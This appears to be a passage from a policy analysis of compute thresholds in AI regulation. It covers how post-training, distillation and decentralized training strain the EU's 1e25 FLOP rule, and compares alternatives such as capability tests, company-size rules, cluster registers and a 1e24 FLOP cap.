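The EU counts compute used for post-training, but post-training may improve a model a lot while barely changing the count. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that teaching a model to use more inference compute can take very little training. Heim and Koessler suggest setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements of this kind. They don't expect post-training to lift a model past others that used orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some methods work better on large models.

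For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos would set the limit at 15% of the original compute instead of the EU's one third, because 15% is about the smallest increase that should produce a reliable improvement. In the scaling law they use, error falls with compute to the power 0.15, so cutting it by 2% takes

$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%. By the same formula, the EU's limit allows a reduction of about 4%. Either limit could miss a small amount of training that adds one dangerous skill.

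Distillation is a larger gap, because the EU leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. For models up to 14 billion parameters, *Scale or Reason?* (2025) finds that distillation usually works better than reinforcement learning and costs much less. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can reduce the compute needed up to tenfold. That is probably too high for distillation alone, because it relies partly on examples in which the distilled model is ten times smaller than the original but not necessarily as capable. When they compare models that perform equally well, the best distilled models need 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

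Two proposed fixes would treat DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model differently. One would regulate any model distilled from a model above the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 used 4e24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 1e25, so its distilled models would stay outside the EU's stricter rules. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 1e24 in the EU. The 14-billion-parameter model's total of about 1.6e24 would exceed that, although the model runs on a gaming card and is far behind the frontier.

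A company could also train a very large model and release only a smaller one distilled from it. A regulator might not notice the larger model if it doesn't check models that companies use only internally.

### When training spreads over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two situations that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates machines at several sites. In decentralized training, many people contribute machines and, in the purest form, nobody is in charge.

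When a known company distributes its training, a regulator can still question it. But distributed training could help someone hide a run by dividing the work among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a small customer. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. All the operations still count toward one model's legal total, but that total becomes harder to discover. Cloud companies might recognize such a run if they shared information about their customers and the data moving between their machines. Kryś and colleagues think work on checking customers' identities and monitoring workloads is going too slowly.

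With decentralized training, a government may have nobody to hold responsible and no single place to stop a run, since the other machines can continue if some drop out. The EU's rule that the coordinator is usually responsible works only if there is a coordinator. No training network had become fully decentralized when Kryś and colleagues wrote, but several startups were aiming for it.

Those startups had raised about $145 million, and one goal was to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. No publicly known decentralized run did so, and even Covenant-72B only matched models from 2023. Such networks are difficult to supervise, but this matters less for now because their models are not near the frontier.

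Kryś and colleagues also expect large companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any useful method the volunteers develop and still have far more chips. Training over slow connections changes where the computing can happen, but the model still needs at least as much computing. Export controls on chips therefore remain useful, and the paper suggests they could also cover memory speed and the equipment that connects chips within a machine. It also lists benefits of decentralized training, including less concentration of power and the chance to train on private data without collecting it in one place. It concludes that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind and defenses improve.

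### Is a rough filter good enough?

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published a widely cited criticism of compute thresholds in 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents her argument to policymakers. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them.

The paper argues that compute is a poor guide to ability because smaller models often beat larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B did better than Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of data. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the 6ND rule (6 × parameters × tokens) they took 7.2e23 and 3.8e24 FLOP. The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute, a substantial difference that a year or two of better methods and data could explain.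 The example supports updating thresholds more strongly than it supports abandoning them.

Cohere also argues that a model's ability is a poor guide to its risk. It compares compute thresholds to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, when the same wattage could power a refrigerator or run through a loose live wire. A model that summarizes patients' notes can do more harm than a similar one that searches a historical archive. Cohere worries that companies will design models to stay just below the threshold, and that safety teams will neglect existing problems such as bias and misinformation.

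Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. They propose compute only as a first filter and would base most AI rules on other things. For example, they would apply rules against biased hiring to hiring systems of any size, and copyright rules to all general-purpose models. In general, they think cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final requirements.

This answers the complaint that thresholds include harmless models. The developer of a harmless model has to do some tests and paperwork, and in the EU it can argue that its model doesn't belong in the stricter group. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because nothing prompts a regulator to look at them. Leading companies' models can be below the threshold too. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model of August 2025, was probably below California's, because it used less training compute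 than GPT-4.5, which was also below it.

The Commission can add models below 1e25 to the stricter group, but first it has to learn that they are dangerous. It can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab 48. But LexisNexis reported in February 2026 that the Commission had given the criteria for systemic risk a low priority for the year, so developers may have little guidance beyond the compute figure.

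### Comparing the alternatives

| Approach | What it covers well | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the number | the largest models, before training starts | capable models that used little compute | regular reviews and less predictable rules |
| Set it relative to the frontier | the few largest models each year | older frontier abilities that have become cheap | finding out how much compute secret runs used |
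| Test capabilities | distilled, fine-tuned and unusually efficient models | models nobody submits, and abilities the tests don't reveal | testing many models, mostly after training |
| Regulate companies by size or spending | everything a large developer does, including inference | startups and volunteer groups | duties for some large companies with harmless models |
| Register large clusters | large training runs and large-scale use | small or scattered hardware | reporting by owners and cloud companies |
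| Cap training at 1e24 FLOP | all new large runs, if countries cooperate | existing models and later gains in efficiency | most frontier development, plus international inspections |

Updating the threshold is the easiest change. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission, recommend reviewing it regularly with advice from expert groups. They also recommend that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run. If the EU raised its threshold to 1e26, only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list would appear to remain above it, Grok-3 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4, though eight others have no numerical estimate. Lowering it to 1e24 would roughly double the number of organizations affected, from under 20 to under 40, by Pistillo and Villalobos' count at the end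 of 2024.

A relative threshold could cover all models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, which would keep the workload fairly stable. Epoch AI projects about 11 notable models in that range in 2030, though its scenarios run from 3 to 56. But if the largest run grows fourfold a year, then after 20 months a new model trained with as much compute as today's largest would fall below the threshold. The compute needed to reach a given ability might also fall three- to tenfold a year. The ratio of the threshold to the compute needed for a given dangerous ability would then grow 12- to 40-fold each year.

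Capability tests measure something closer to what regulators care about than compute does. Cohere suggests covering models that score in the top percentiles on regularly updated benchmarks. This would include an efficient small model, but the score needed to qualify would rise as models improved, so a dangerous ability would stop triggering the rules once most models had it. A fixed level of ability avoids this problem, but more and more small developers would have to pay for tests, which is why Heim and Koessler would test only the models that a compute threshold has already selected.

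Rules that apply to companies above a certain size avoid arguments about which operations count toward a compute threshold. They can also cover a company's experiments, unreleased models and distilled models. Companies that spend billions on computing are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A size rule would miss a startup with a dangerous model, so it works best alongside a test of the models.

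Biden's order set a precedent for registering clusters by requiring owners to report those above a certain computing speed. Clusters can run models as well as train them, so a register also shows who could use very large amounts of inference compute. A 2026 modelling study by Rahman suggests that registering clusters by speed alone may not be enough, and that governments should add memory thresholds and chip tracking.

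Scher and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, propose a much stricter international agreement that would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP, because they think superintelligent AI could kill everyone. The cap would rule out a new model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. It would stop companies from training dangerous models instead of only requiring companies to report and test those models.

Efficiency gains would weaken a fixed cap of 1e24 FLOP. Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP to train, and an equally capable model could be trained under the cap after 5.7 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, or after 2.7 years if it fell tenfold a year. It would probably fall more slowly without large training runs, because the biggest known efficiency improvements help more in larger runs. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, which goes much further than any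 current law. Open-weight models already trained with more than 1e24 FLOP would remain in circulation.

### Thresholds in three possible futures

Compute thresholds should keep working if frontier capability stays expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's yearly spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of close to $40 billion in late 2026. If new abilities keep requiring budgets like that, regulators can identify the developers in advance and raise the threshold as leading models use more compute. A rule based on company size would cover most leading models that use less training compute than expected.

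If new abilities become cheap after a lag, a compute threshold lets governments see each one early but not contain it for long. The lag is currently under a year for people who can download an open-weight model, and perhaps four years or more for those who train from scratch on ordinary text. Governments could use that time to learn what the models can do, fix vulnerable software and prepare for misuse. They could also decide whether a particular model is safe to release openly, since open release shortens the lag more than anything else.

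If regulators kept lowering the threshold to cover the same ability as it took less compute to train, the rules would eventually apply to university groups and then hobbyists. At that point it makes more sense to protect the likely targets of attacks, whichever model an attacker uses. Kryś and colleagues likewise call for more research on how society can withstand widely available AI.

If a new algorithm let even the first human-level AI be trained with little compute, no threshold now in law would cover it. Byrnes's estimate of 2e22 FLOP is 1/500 of the EU's main threshold and 1/50 of the proposed cap. A threshold of 1e22 FLOP would cover such a system, but it would also cover anyone who rents about $17,000 of computing at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. Ten H100s would also be hard to notice in a register of large clusters.

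Policy could still help in this case, especially before the algorithm became public. If a large company found it first, a rule based on company size could require the company to report the sudden fall in computing needs and to guard the method as closely as its best models' parameters. That might give a government months to prepare, but the rule wouldn't help if a small team discovered the algorithm and published it.

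Running AI on a large scale would still take a lot of hardware. If one gaming card could run one system at human speed, a million systems would need about a million cards or an equivalent data center. Chip tracking and cluster registration could therefore still show who was able to run AI on that scale, though they couldn't stop individuals from running a single system.

Criminal and liability law would still apply, since neither depends on how much compute a model used. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software makers could use the same cheap AI to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Restricting the research itself would address the problem more directly, but governments would have to supervise thousands of small teams without knowing what the algorithm looks like.
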